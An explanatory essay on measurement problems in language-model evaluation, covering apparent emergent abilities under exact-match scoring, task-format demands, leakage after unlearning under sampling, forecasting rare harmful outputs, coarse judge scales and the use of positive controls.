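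Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, then available in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scoring by exact match reproduced the published jumps for answers of four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn an output into the correct answer, and found that the models improved steadily with size. Four sizes are too few to rule out a jump between two of them, but the two curves differ only in scoring because they come from the same outputs. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match, so the smaller models had some ability to do the task.

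The wider evidence came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures, since many of the jumps would appear under popular measures anyway. A direct test is more convincing. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

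Schaeffer and colleagues also produced an apparent jump by changing the measure. They trained networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. Their findings don't rule out real jumps, as they explicitly acknowledged.

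### Jumps that survive a graded score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text, and found that models of different sizes followed the same curve. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four were the exam collections MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in both languages.

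Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exam collections with graded measures. The probability of the correct option showed the same turning point. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but this did not mean that the models had begun to learn the answers. A model that is guessing can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. On a question with four options, putting all the probability on one option at random gives an average score of 1.5, while giving each option 25% scores 0.75. Before the turning point, the models did no better than 0.75. LaMDA's smooth Brier curves could also partly reflect less confident guesses.

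The evidence is weaker for mathematics. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match on answers that follow a chain of written reasoning, so the p^L effect could explain some or all of that turning point. The loss value of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokenizer, because loss values from different corpora are not comparable.

Most published curves use one trained model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models many times from different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would see a sudden jump if a smaller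 model happened to fail and a larger one happened to succeed. But the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually with size. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared abruptly.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. This score arguably still depends on a single bad digit, much as exact match does. Their experiment with MMLU is less open to that objection. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% because the models did not answer in the required format, and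 the others scored 25% or more. The loss on the correct answers, an ordinary graded measure, was also clustered, while the training loss had a single peak.

With only 5% MMLU questions, nearly all the runs had an accuracy close to zero, but their losses fell into separate clusters. A more sensitive measure therefore does not always make a sudden change look gradual. It is uncertain how far the result extends to large models. Training them hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues relied on small models and partial resets.

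They attribute the jump on MMLU mainly to learning the multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues' results suggest that format is not the whole explanation, because models that stayed at chance on MMLU improved from the start on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with similar multiple-choice prompts. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU is harder, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

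A graded measure such as loss can also change smoothly while a count of complete outputs jumps. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a very small model on Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss curve showed no sudden change, but counts of correct and incorrect words did, and Hong and Hong took this as evidence of a real reorganisation. But a word is correct only if all its letters are correct. If each letter is correct with probability p, a word of L letters is correct with probability p^L, so the number of correct words would rise rapidly even if the model's single-letter predictions improved smoothly.

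By early 2026 the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Zhao and colleagues still call emergence one of the most heated debates in AI, but they accept that thresholds can create false jumps. Du and colleagues accept this in principle for some tasks' scores but dispute it for MMLU and C-Eval. Schaeffer and colleagues had already allowed that some jumps might be real. The open questions are what causes the jumps that remain under graded scoring, and whether anyone can forecast them. A jump in exact match is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, and a smooth average over many training runs is also weak evidence against one, since each run may have jumped at a different model size.

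### Formats that penalise weaker models

A skill can also seem to emerge late because smaller models struggle with the way a test poses the question. Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands, and have long argued about their effect on tests of children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when an adult names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that requires speech would miss what they understand.

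Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same problem in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured four skills, each in a less demanding and a more demanding format:

| Skill | Less demanding format | More demanding format |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Read the word's probability after the passage | Ask which word comes next, then read its probability |
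| Recognising grammatical sentences | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct |
| Completing number patterns | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Have the model write the answer |
| Solving trick questions | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Have the model write the answer |

The less demanding format usually gave better results, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for three of the four skills, but not for trick questions. One family of models, Pythia, did not follow the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested a single model, OLMo 7B, on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding format revealed both skills earlier. Two teams using different formats could therefore agree on what a model has learned but disagree about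 the model size or stage of training at which the skill emerged.

Part of the gap may reflect guessing rather than hidden ability. A model with no skill at number patterns can still pick the right option by luck, but it will almost never write the right answer that way, so it too would show a large gap. The grammar test avoids this problem because both formats offer two choices, but there the relationship with size was only just significant (p = 0.046). It was clearer for word prediction (p = 0.005). Loftus's warning about scales also applies, because Hu and Frank measured the gaps in log odds or log probability, and a gap that shrinks on those scales may not shrink in percentage points. Their results are strong evidence that the format matters, but somewhat weaker evidence about how much more it penalises smaller models.

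### Knowledge that greedy decoding misses

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text, without damaging the rest. Researchers usually test it by asking about the removed material and scoring the greedy answer. If the training has only moved the right answer from first place to second, the unlearning scores as a complete success, even though users may still get that answer when replies are sampled.

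In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword that answered the question. The model appeared to have lost the knowledge under greedy decoding, but when they sampled many replies to the same questions, some were correct.

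Scholten and colleagues used the number of leaks among n samples to calculate an upper confidence bound on the probability that the next sample would leak. The bound exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. Because an upper bound includes an allowance for sampling error, this does not mean that 38% of the replies leaked, or that the true leak rate was above 10% for all those questions. The allowance shrinks as n grows. By the rule of three, 1,024 samples with no leaks give a bound of about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and it would take about 87 leaks to push the bound above 10%. With fewer than 29 samples, the bound would exceed 10% even if nothing leaked.

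Many leakage scores are graded, for example by how much of the true answer a reply contains. For these, Scholten and colleagues used a bound that makes no assumption about the distribution of scores. It adds √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the observed share of replies above a chosen level of leakage, where n is the number of samples and 1 − α is the confidence. At 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, this adds 3.8 percentage points. Even if no reply exceeded the chosen level, the bound would therefore be 3.8%, more than ten times the 0.3% available with yes-or-no scoring. Graded scores record partial leaks, but this bound makes very low leak rates harder to demonstrate.

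Averaging over samples can still hide leaks. Scholten and colleagues compared several unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. For two simple methods based on reversing the usual training, the average score over samples matched the greedy score, but individual replies varied widely, and some revealed much more than the average. Whether the average or the worst reply matters depends on the use, since one leak may be enough if the secret is a password.

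Sampling can produce a whole forgotten answer far more often than the p^L model might suggest, because tokens are not independent. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that once sampling produces the first sensitive token, the model often gives the remaining ones with high confidence. If the first token has a probability of 2% and the rest are nearly certain, the full answer appears about once in 50 samples, compared with about three times in a billion if each of five tokens independently had a probability of 2%. Greedy decoding misses the answer in both cases because it never selects the first sensitive token.

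### Counting leaks over many samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues built their measure, leak@k, around the most revealing reply in a set. They score each reply from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete leakage), and define leak@k as the expected highest score among k independent replies to the same question. If replies either leak or do not, and each leaks with probability q, then

leak@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

When q = 1%, leak@1 is 1% and leak@128 is 72%. A larger k makes the test more sensitive, but a high value at large k does not mean that a typical reply is likely to leak.

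The researchers estimated the measure by generating 200 replies per question and calculating the chance that a random draw of k replies would include a leak. If c of n replies leak, that chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This uses all 200 replies, so it gives a steadier estimate than drawing k replies once. For graded scores, they repeated the calculation at every level of leakage and combined the results.

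They tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, using a separate language model to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table gives the average over questions for the original model and four unlearning methods. The last row is a control model trained from scratch without the facts the unlearning methods were meant to remove.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
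| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods offer only an illusion of forgetting. Leakage did rise sharply with k for nearly every method, but the control reached 0.622 without having seen the facts, which complicates that conclusion. TOFU's authors are invented, so the control must have guessed or been wrongly credited for some replies. With 128 attempts, a model can hit on a plausible profession or birthplace by chance. Another benchmark includes a question about which number would replace bus route 666. A model trained without the relevant news articles gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

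Comparison with the control separates some of this luck from memory. At k = 128, the original model exceeded the control by 0.264 and NPO by 0.123, so NPO had removed roughly half of the excess. BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored below the control at both values of k, so on this measure they revealed the facts less often than a model that had never learned them.

RULE, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, scored far below the control. During training, RULE repeatedly samples from the model and adds any leaking replies to the material to be forgotten. A model that lacked the facts would guess them more often than RULE's model does, so the low score suggests that RULE's model actively suppresses the right answers. That may be what a company wants if it is trying to keep certain text from users, but the control's score is a better target than zero for a model meant to behave as though it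 had never seen the data.

The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO in a single reply, but more over 128 replies. Scholten and colleagues' method, which trains the model to vary its replies less on forgotten topics, did slightly worse than plain NPO at both values of k in this comparison. Its original tests used another model and a score based on word overlap, so the disagreement may come from the model, the score or both.

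A leakage score near zero can also come from a broken model. Reisizadeh and colleagues took a model trained with NPO, an unlearning method, and tested it on multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Its score stayed at 26%, about what guessing would give, however many replies they sampled. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they removed the options and let the model reply freely, it produced gibberish and received a leakage score of zero. That score shows that the model did not reveal the knowledge in this test, but it is poor evidence that the training removed that knowledge specifically, because the model could not produce a sensible reply.

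### Behaviours too rare for a test set

Even 200 replies per question are too few to find a behaviour that occurs once in a million. Safety tests often use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may receive billions. If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one is 0.1% in a test of 1,000 queries and 63% across a million queries.

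Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a test in which none occurs. For each query, they use the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's reply shows the behaviour, instead of a yes-or-no result. This probability varies enormously between queries, and much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries where it is highest. They then forecast the highest probability among, for example, 100,000 queries from the probabilities for 1,000.

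Their forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare values. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it. Extending the line gives the scores to expect in a larger set. Along this line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

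Suppose that the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 1.78 for the riskiest query in 100,000, which implies a probability of about 1.7%. The forecast depends heavily on the starting values. If the probability for the riskiest query in 1,000 were 10⁻⁴·⁵, the same calculation would give 0.3%.

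To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of several dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped distribution to all the scores, underestimated it in 72%.

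The accuracy figures rest on the favourable assumption that queries in deployment resemble those in the test. This would not hold for an attacker who learns from failed attempts. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, which they could compute in a single pass through the model. This made it practical to check the forecasts against 100,000 queries, but a model may give the same harmful instructions in many other words, so the probability of one answer can be much lower than the probability of any harmful reply.

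Other methods estimate the probability of any harmful reply to a particular query. The difficulty is cost. For some queries, harmful replies appear only after 10,000 or more samples, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Its solution is importance sampling, which draws replies from a deliberately less safe model and corrects for the difference:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ B(o) × P(o)/Q(o)

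Here B(o) is 1 if reply o is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(o) is its probability under the model being tested, and Q(o) is its probability under the less safe model. Suppose the less safe model gives 20 harmful replies in 500, and each is 1,000 times as probable under that model as under the tested one. The estimate is 20/500 ÷ 1,000, or one harmful reply in 25,000. Finding 20 such replies by sampling directly from the tested model would take about 500,000 samples.

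The two models must be unsafe in similar ways. If the tested model gives a kind of harmful reply that the less safe model almost never gives, the sample will probably contain none, and the estimate will be too low with no visible warning. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without the second model. They generate many replies in parallel from the tested model, pause at intervals, and devote more of the remaining samples to the partial replies that seem most likely to become harmful. In methods of this kind, the copies of a partial reply share its original weight, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimated rate. The researchers report that their method is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on safety tasks.

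A related problem is estimating how often queries of some kind would trigger a behaviour when the inputs that trigger it are rare. Standard methods for rare events make small changes to an input and check whether the event comes closer to happening, which is awkward with text because words do not change by small amounts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore searches the model's activations, which can vary continuously.

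Every method that counts harmful replies also depends on the accuracy of the judge that labels them. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, direct sampling will produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

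## Judges and classifiers too coarse for the effect they score

Open-ended replies need a grader, which may be a judge model with a rubric, a classifier trained on human-labelled replies, or a human rater. Each reduces a reply to one of a few values, so an intervention can change the reply without changing its score.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this loss with a model from psychological testing. The model represents a judge's impression of a reply as a continuous value, Z, which a series of rising thresholds converts into a score. On a five-point scale, the reply scores 4 if Z lies between the threshold for 4 and the threshold for 5. A change in Z that crosses no threshold does not change the score, just as a small change to the margin can leave a "no" in place. Adding points to the scale adds thresholds, but these help only if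 they fall between the Z values of the replies being compared.

Judges also leave many of the available points unused. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judge models rate 15,406 replies in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five. Some of those values were very rare, so the researchers calculated an effective number of levels:

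effective levels = 1 / Σ p_k²

Here p_k is the share of replies with score k, and the sum is the chance that two randomly chosen replies get the same score. Five equally common scores give five effective levels. The judges had 7.0 to 9.9 effective levels on the 0–100 scale, 3.3 to 4.2 on a 1–5 scale, and 1.7 to 2.0 when they could only accept or reject. The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale, but it gave only two or three times as many effective levels.

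Scores also tend to bunch at the top. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 judge models rate replies one at a time. The replies came from pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred reply higher in 50.1% of pairs, lower in 7.4%, and the same in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B gave ties in 69% of pairs. The bunching varies between judges. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen judges' scores for solutions to research-level mathematics problems were heavily concentrated near 10 out of 10, a ceiling effect, while GPT-OSS judges used much of the range.

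A pass-or-fail verdict hides any change that doesn't move a reply across the cutoff. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, considers a change that moves every reply proportionally further from the cutoff, so that good replies get better and bad ones get worse but no verdict changes. A third grade, such as "partially met", adds a second threshold that some replies will cross. Cole constructed 14 such changes from one judge's scores on mathematics and science answers, and all 14 were visible with three grades but none with two. The statistical model behind the analysis fitted those answers only roughly and failed on a set of medical answers.

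### A steering effect on one scale and a flat line on another

In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) tested whether steering can make a model's replies more empathetic. The study used two facets of empathy from EPITOME, a scheme that rates replies to people seeking emotional support at level 0, 1 or 2 on each facet. The affective facet is warmth towards the person, and the cognitive facet is showing an understanding of what that person is going through. For each facet, Jisun computed a steering direction from 100 exchanges at level 2 and 100 at level 0. In all three models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B), the directions separated the level 2 exchanges from the level 0 ones, even after a correction for surface wording.

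Jisun then steered each model along these directions, at doses from −8 to +8, while it replied to 50 prompts. Two judge models, GPT-4o and moonshot-v1-128k, rated the replies from 1 to 7 on both facets. A classifier trained on EPITOME labels gave a probability for each level, and Jisun used these probabilities to calculate the expected level, p₁ + 2p₂. This score is graded, so a reply can rise from 0.9 to 1.2 while level 1 remains the most probable.

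Before interpreting any result, Jisun ran a positive control to check whether each instrument could distinguish unsteered replies to emotional prompts from those to neutral prompts. The table gives the separation as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores in standard deviations. The classifier scored 40 replies of each kind, and the judges scored 40 replies to emotional prompts and 10 to neutral prompts.

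| Facet and model | GPT-4o | moonshot | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective, Llama | 4.16 | 3.19 | 3.5 |
| Affective, Qwen | 4.26 | 2.98 | 3.1 |
| Affective, Gemma | 3.65 | 3.26 | 4.8 |
| Cognitive, Llama | 2.65 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| Cognitive, Qwen | 3.25 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Cognitive, Gemma | 2.68 | 1.53 | 0.67 |

All three instruments separated the replies strongly on warmth (the affective facet), but only GPT-4o did so in every model on understanding (the cognitive facet). The two judges' scores also agreed well on warmth (0.70 to 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on understanding (−0.02 to 0.44).

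Compared with no steering, a dose of +8 raised Qwen's average expected level on the affective classifier by 0.29, about 26% of the natural gap of 1.10 between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The gains were much smaller in Llama (0.11, or 8% of its gap) and Gemma (0.05, or 4%), and Llama's appeared only at a layer where the direction was more entangled with surface wording. Twelve random directions of the same size raised Qwen's score by only 0.016 on average, and the cognitive direction did not raise it at all, so Qwen's gain was not a generic effect of disturbing the model.

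It is less clear that a reader would find Qwen's steered replies warmer. GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.66 points across the full range of doses, but the moonshot judge's ratings did not confirm the rise. The steering direction and the classifier both derive from EPITOME labels, so the classifier may have measured emotional vocabulary rather than empathy.

On the cognitive facet, the curves were flat in every model, although steering had rewritten much of the text. The cognitive classifier is poor at detecting small changes. It never predicted the middle level on 617 held-out replies. Only 23 of those replies belonged there, so ignoring the level lowered its accuracy by at most 3.7 points. But with so few middle examples to learn from, the classifier had little chance to learn what a modest improvement in understanding looks like. Its expected level can still vary, because probability can move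 between levels 0 and 2.

To test whether the classifier's score rises when a reply shows more understanding, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair opened and closed with the same warm words. In the middle, one named the person's particular experience and the other acknowledged it only generically. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs. The average difference was 0.12, or 0.38 standard deviations of the paired differences (d_z), which is not statistically significant in so small a sample (p = 0.16).

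Jisun therefore calls the effect of cognitive steering "unmeasurable" rather than reporting a null result. A rise in the score would have shown that the classifier could detect an improvement, but the score stayed flat. That could happen if steering did nothing, or if the classifier missed an improvement as large as the gap between the better and worse replies in each pair.

The 16 pairs do not show that the classifier is sensitive, but they are too few to show that it is insensitive. If the true d_z is 0.38, a test needs about 55 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Jisun scored the pairs only with the classifiers, not with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had separated emotional from neutral replies on the cognitive facet by more than 2.6 standard deviations in every model, and its curve under cognitive steering was also flat. Scoring the pairs with GPT-4o would take little effort and would show whether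 it can tell the paired replies apart. If it can, its flat curve is evidence that steering had little effect.

A coarse instrument can still register a large effect. When Jisun removed the cognitive direction from every layer of Gemma, the classifier's cognitive score fell from 0.31 to 0.11. That drop is about as large as the gap between Gemma's emotional and neutral replies, which the classifier had already been shown to detect. GPT-4o's rating also fell, by 0.40 points, but the replies had shrunk from about 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o rates longer replies higher. After adjusting for length and prompt, the drop in GPT-4o's rating was 0.13 and no longer significant, while the drop in the classifier's score barely changed.

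Jisun also asked six volunteers to compare replies, and tested them with the same kind of control. In eight pairs written to differ in warmth, the volunteers picked the intended reply in 23 of the 42 judgements where they expressed a preference. In eight pairs written to differ in understanding, they picked it in 21 of 47. Both results are close to chance. On eight pairs of steered and unsteered replies from Qwen, they chose the unsteered reply 16 times and the steered one 13 times, and called the pair equal 19 times.

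These last figures don't show whether people notice the steering, because the same volunteers had not reliably noticed differences that Jisun had put there on purpose. The pairs may be as much at fault as the panel, since one person wrote them all and readers may not share that person's idea of warmth. The panel was also small. Even if all 42 judgements were independent, 23 correct choices would be compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 70%.

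Human raters can also fail because the text may not contain the information they need. In a study Shin reports, nine people read 29 sessions and judged whether a model had actually done what it was supposed to do. Their agreement was barely above chance, and the majority identified none of the sessions in which it had. Only a tenth rater, who also consulted the log of the model's tool calls, came near the true number. One person is weak evidence, but a finer rating scale would not have helped the other nine.

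### The answer format can decide which evaluator wins

Shin's main experiment, which compared two evaluators on 720 replies, also shows how coarseness can reverse a ranking. Three models wrote the replies in matched pairs, with and without a prompt meant to induce a trait. The traits were sycophancy, encouraging dependence and inventing shared memories. One evaluator was a linear probe on the activations of a small auditor model with 146 million parameters. The probe was trained on replies from two of the three models and tested on replies from the third. The other evaluator was a frontier model with no training on the task.

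Shin scored both evaluators against two sets of labels, one for whether the model had been given an inducing prompt and one for whether its reply showed the trait. The frontier judge normally answered only yes or no, while the auditor gave a continuous score. To compare them in the same format, Shin also tested them with both scores continuous, using the judge's probability of "yes", and with both binary, cutting the auditor's score at 0.5. The table gives the AUC, where 50 is chance.

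| Format | Exposure: auditor | Exposure: judge | Manifestation: auditor | Manifestation: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor scores, judge answers yes or no | 80.4 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 81.1 |
| Both give scores | 80.4 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
| Both answer yes or no | 73.6 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 81.1 |

When the auditor was allowed to give finer answers than the judge, it did better on exposure and the judge did better on manifestation. When both used the same answer format, the difference on exposure was too small to distinguish from zero, and the judge was still clearly better on manifestation. A buyer who saw only the unequal comparison on exposure would conclude that the small auditor was the better detector, even though much of its lead came from the finer answer format.

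The format explains only part of the judge's improvement on exposure, because the question also changed. The yes-or-no judge was asked about manifestation even when Shin scored it on exposure, while the version with probabilities was asked about exposure directly. Cutting the auditor's scores changed only the format, so the resulting drops of 6.8 points on exposure and 3.0 on manifestation are a cleaner measure of the effect of coarseness.

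On manifestation, the judge's verdicts missed 64 of the 225 replies that showed a trait but wrongly flagged only about two of the other 495. This pattern fits a high threshold for flagging a trait. The judge's probabilities ranked the replies far better than its verdicts did, so many of the misses probably reflect that threshold and not an inability to detect the trait. The 95.8 may overstate the judge's performance, because another frontier model labelled the replies and the two models may make the same mistakes. Shin treats this half of the comparison as provisional until people have checked the labels.

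### Whether a finer scale adds information or noise

Some researchers object to the obvious remedy, giving judges more points to choose from, because they think it only invites meaningless distinctions. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) used a scale of 0, 1 and 2 for this reason, citing ELITR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4's scores out of ten distinguished only three levels of quality as rated by people. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how much judges' verdicts change when the prompt changes, found much more inconsistency on a five-point scale than on yes-or-no tasks. Collapsing the five points into "high" and "low" recovered 59% of the lost consistency.

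The extra points on a finer scale may still be useful even if judges apply them inconsistently. Two people measuring a table will disagree more often in millimetres than in metres, but the millimetres are still more informative. A better test is whether the finer scale correctly ranks items that the coarser scale scores the same.

Girrbach and colleagues also had the same 12 judges rate the replies from 1 to 10, which makes it possible to check whether a finer scale helps. Compared with the 1–5 scale, the share of pairs in the right order rose by an average of 9.4 percentage points, and the share in the wrong order rose by 8.2. About 53% of the broken ties therefore went the right way, barely better than chance. Llama 3 70B did much better, with 11.1 points more in the right order and 4.3 more in the wrong order. For InternLM2.5 20B the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, so the finer scale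 broke its ties no better than chance.

Part of this noise probably came from sampling the judges' ratings, since even the steadiest judges gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Gondara and colleagues used greedy decoding and got a better result with the finer scale. For all three of their judges, the reply a judge scored highest was also a top reply by GPT-4's ratings 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points more often on a 0–100 scale than on a 1–5 scale. When they fine-tuned models on the replies one judge had selected, they could not detect a difference between the two scales, but their experiment could have missed a small one.

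A judge's probabilities for each score provide more usable detail than adding points to the scale does. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally that two different assessments can produce the same most probable score. Suppose a judge is split 55 to 45 between 4 and 5 on one reply, and 55 to 45 between 4 and 3 on another. Both replies get a 4, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.45 and 3.55.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, identified the better reply more accurately than taking the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the average identified the better reply in 72% of those ties. Widening the scale to 99 points raised GPT-4o's ties to 20% and lowered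 the accuracy of its most probable score from 84.0% to 81.7%. With averaging, the number of points matters little. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared averaged scores on five-point and seven-point scales and found no improvement (0.263 against 0.254 on a medical benchmark).

Averaging a judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, can also fail. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before rating a single reply, the spread of its probabilities shrank by more than half, leaving less detail for the average to recover. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, Qwen3 14B picked the better reply 74% of the time with its written ratings but only 64% with weighted averages, apparently because its probabilities were badly calibrated.

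Studies that compare judges with people differ on which scale works best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the closest agreement on a 0–5 scale (0.853, where 1 is perfect), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). The researchers allowed fractions on all three scales, so they compared ranges of numbers, and their results are not evidence that coarser scoring works better.

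Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that LLM judges made smaller errors on finer scales. They had ten recent models rate sentiment and toxicity. After conversion to a common 1–7 range, the average error per item was 0.44 points on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 on scales of seven whole numbers. Some of that difference arises because the target was an average of at least ten human ratings, which a whole number can rarely match exactly.

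The intervention and its control must be scored on the same scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity, and varied only the scale. Changing a single feature, such as the number of points or whether the scale included negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the full range on average. It also moved roughly one text in five between the low, middle and high thirds of the scale. On the classifier's range from 0 to 2, a shift of a tenth of the range would be 0.2, more than two thirds of the gain from steering Qwen.

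## Showing that a test could have detected the effect

Jisun had no evidence that the classifier could detect an improvement, so did not report a null result for cognitive steering. Drug regulators apply the same caution to clinical trials. Suppose a trial compares a new painkiller with an established one and finds equal relief in both groups. The new drug may work as well as the old one, or neither may have done anything, perhaps because the pain faded by itself. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, treats equal results as evidence that the new drug works only if the trial could have told an effective drug from an ineffective one. It calls this ability assay sensitivity.

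A third group of patients, who take a placebo, provides a direct check. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new drug matches the established one, the new drug probably works. If all three groups do equally well, the trial failed to detect the effect of a drug known to work, so its result is not evidence for or against the new drug. Where a placebo would be unethical, investigators have to argue from earlier trials in which the established drug beat a placebo, and show that they ran the new trial properly.

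Most null results in tests of AI systems come from comparing an intervention with a matched control, which is like comparing a new drug with a placebo without also testing an established drug. ICH also says that when a placebo-controlled trial aims to show that a drug has no harmful effect, the critical question is whether the trial could have revealed one.

### Positive controls of the right size

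The equivalent of the established drug is a positive control. The refund team with the yes-or-no record could add one by telling the model that a manager has already approved the refund. Suppose this sentence adds 5 to the margin, moving every request from −1.39 to +3.61. Every "no" becomes "yes", and the test passes its control. The sentence about loyalty, which adds 0.77, still changes no answers. The control shows that the prompts reach the model and that the program reads the answers correctly, but the yes-or-no record still cannot detect an effect smaller than 1.39. A control that added about 0.8 would have revealed this problem.

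A positive control should have an effect about as small as the one the test is meant to detect. This is hard to arrange because the experimenter must already know the size of the control's effect, and people tend to have good measurements only of large effects.

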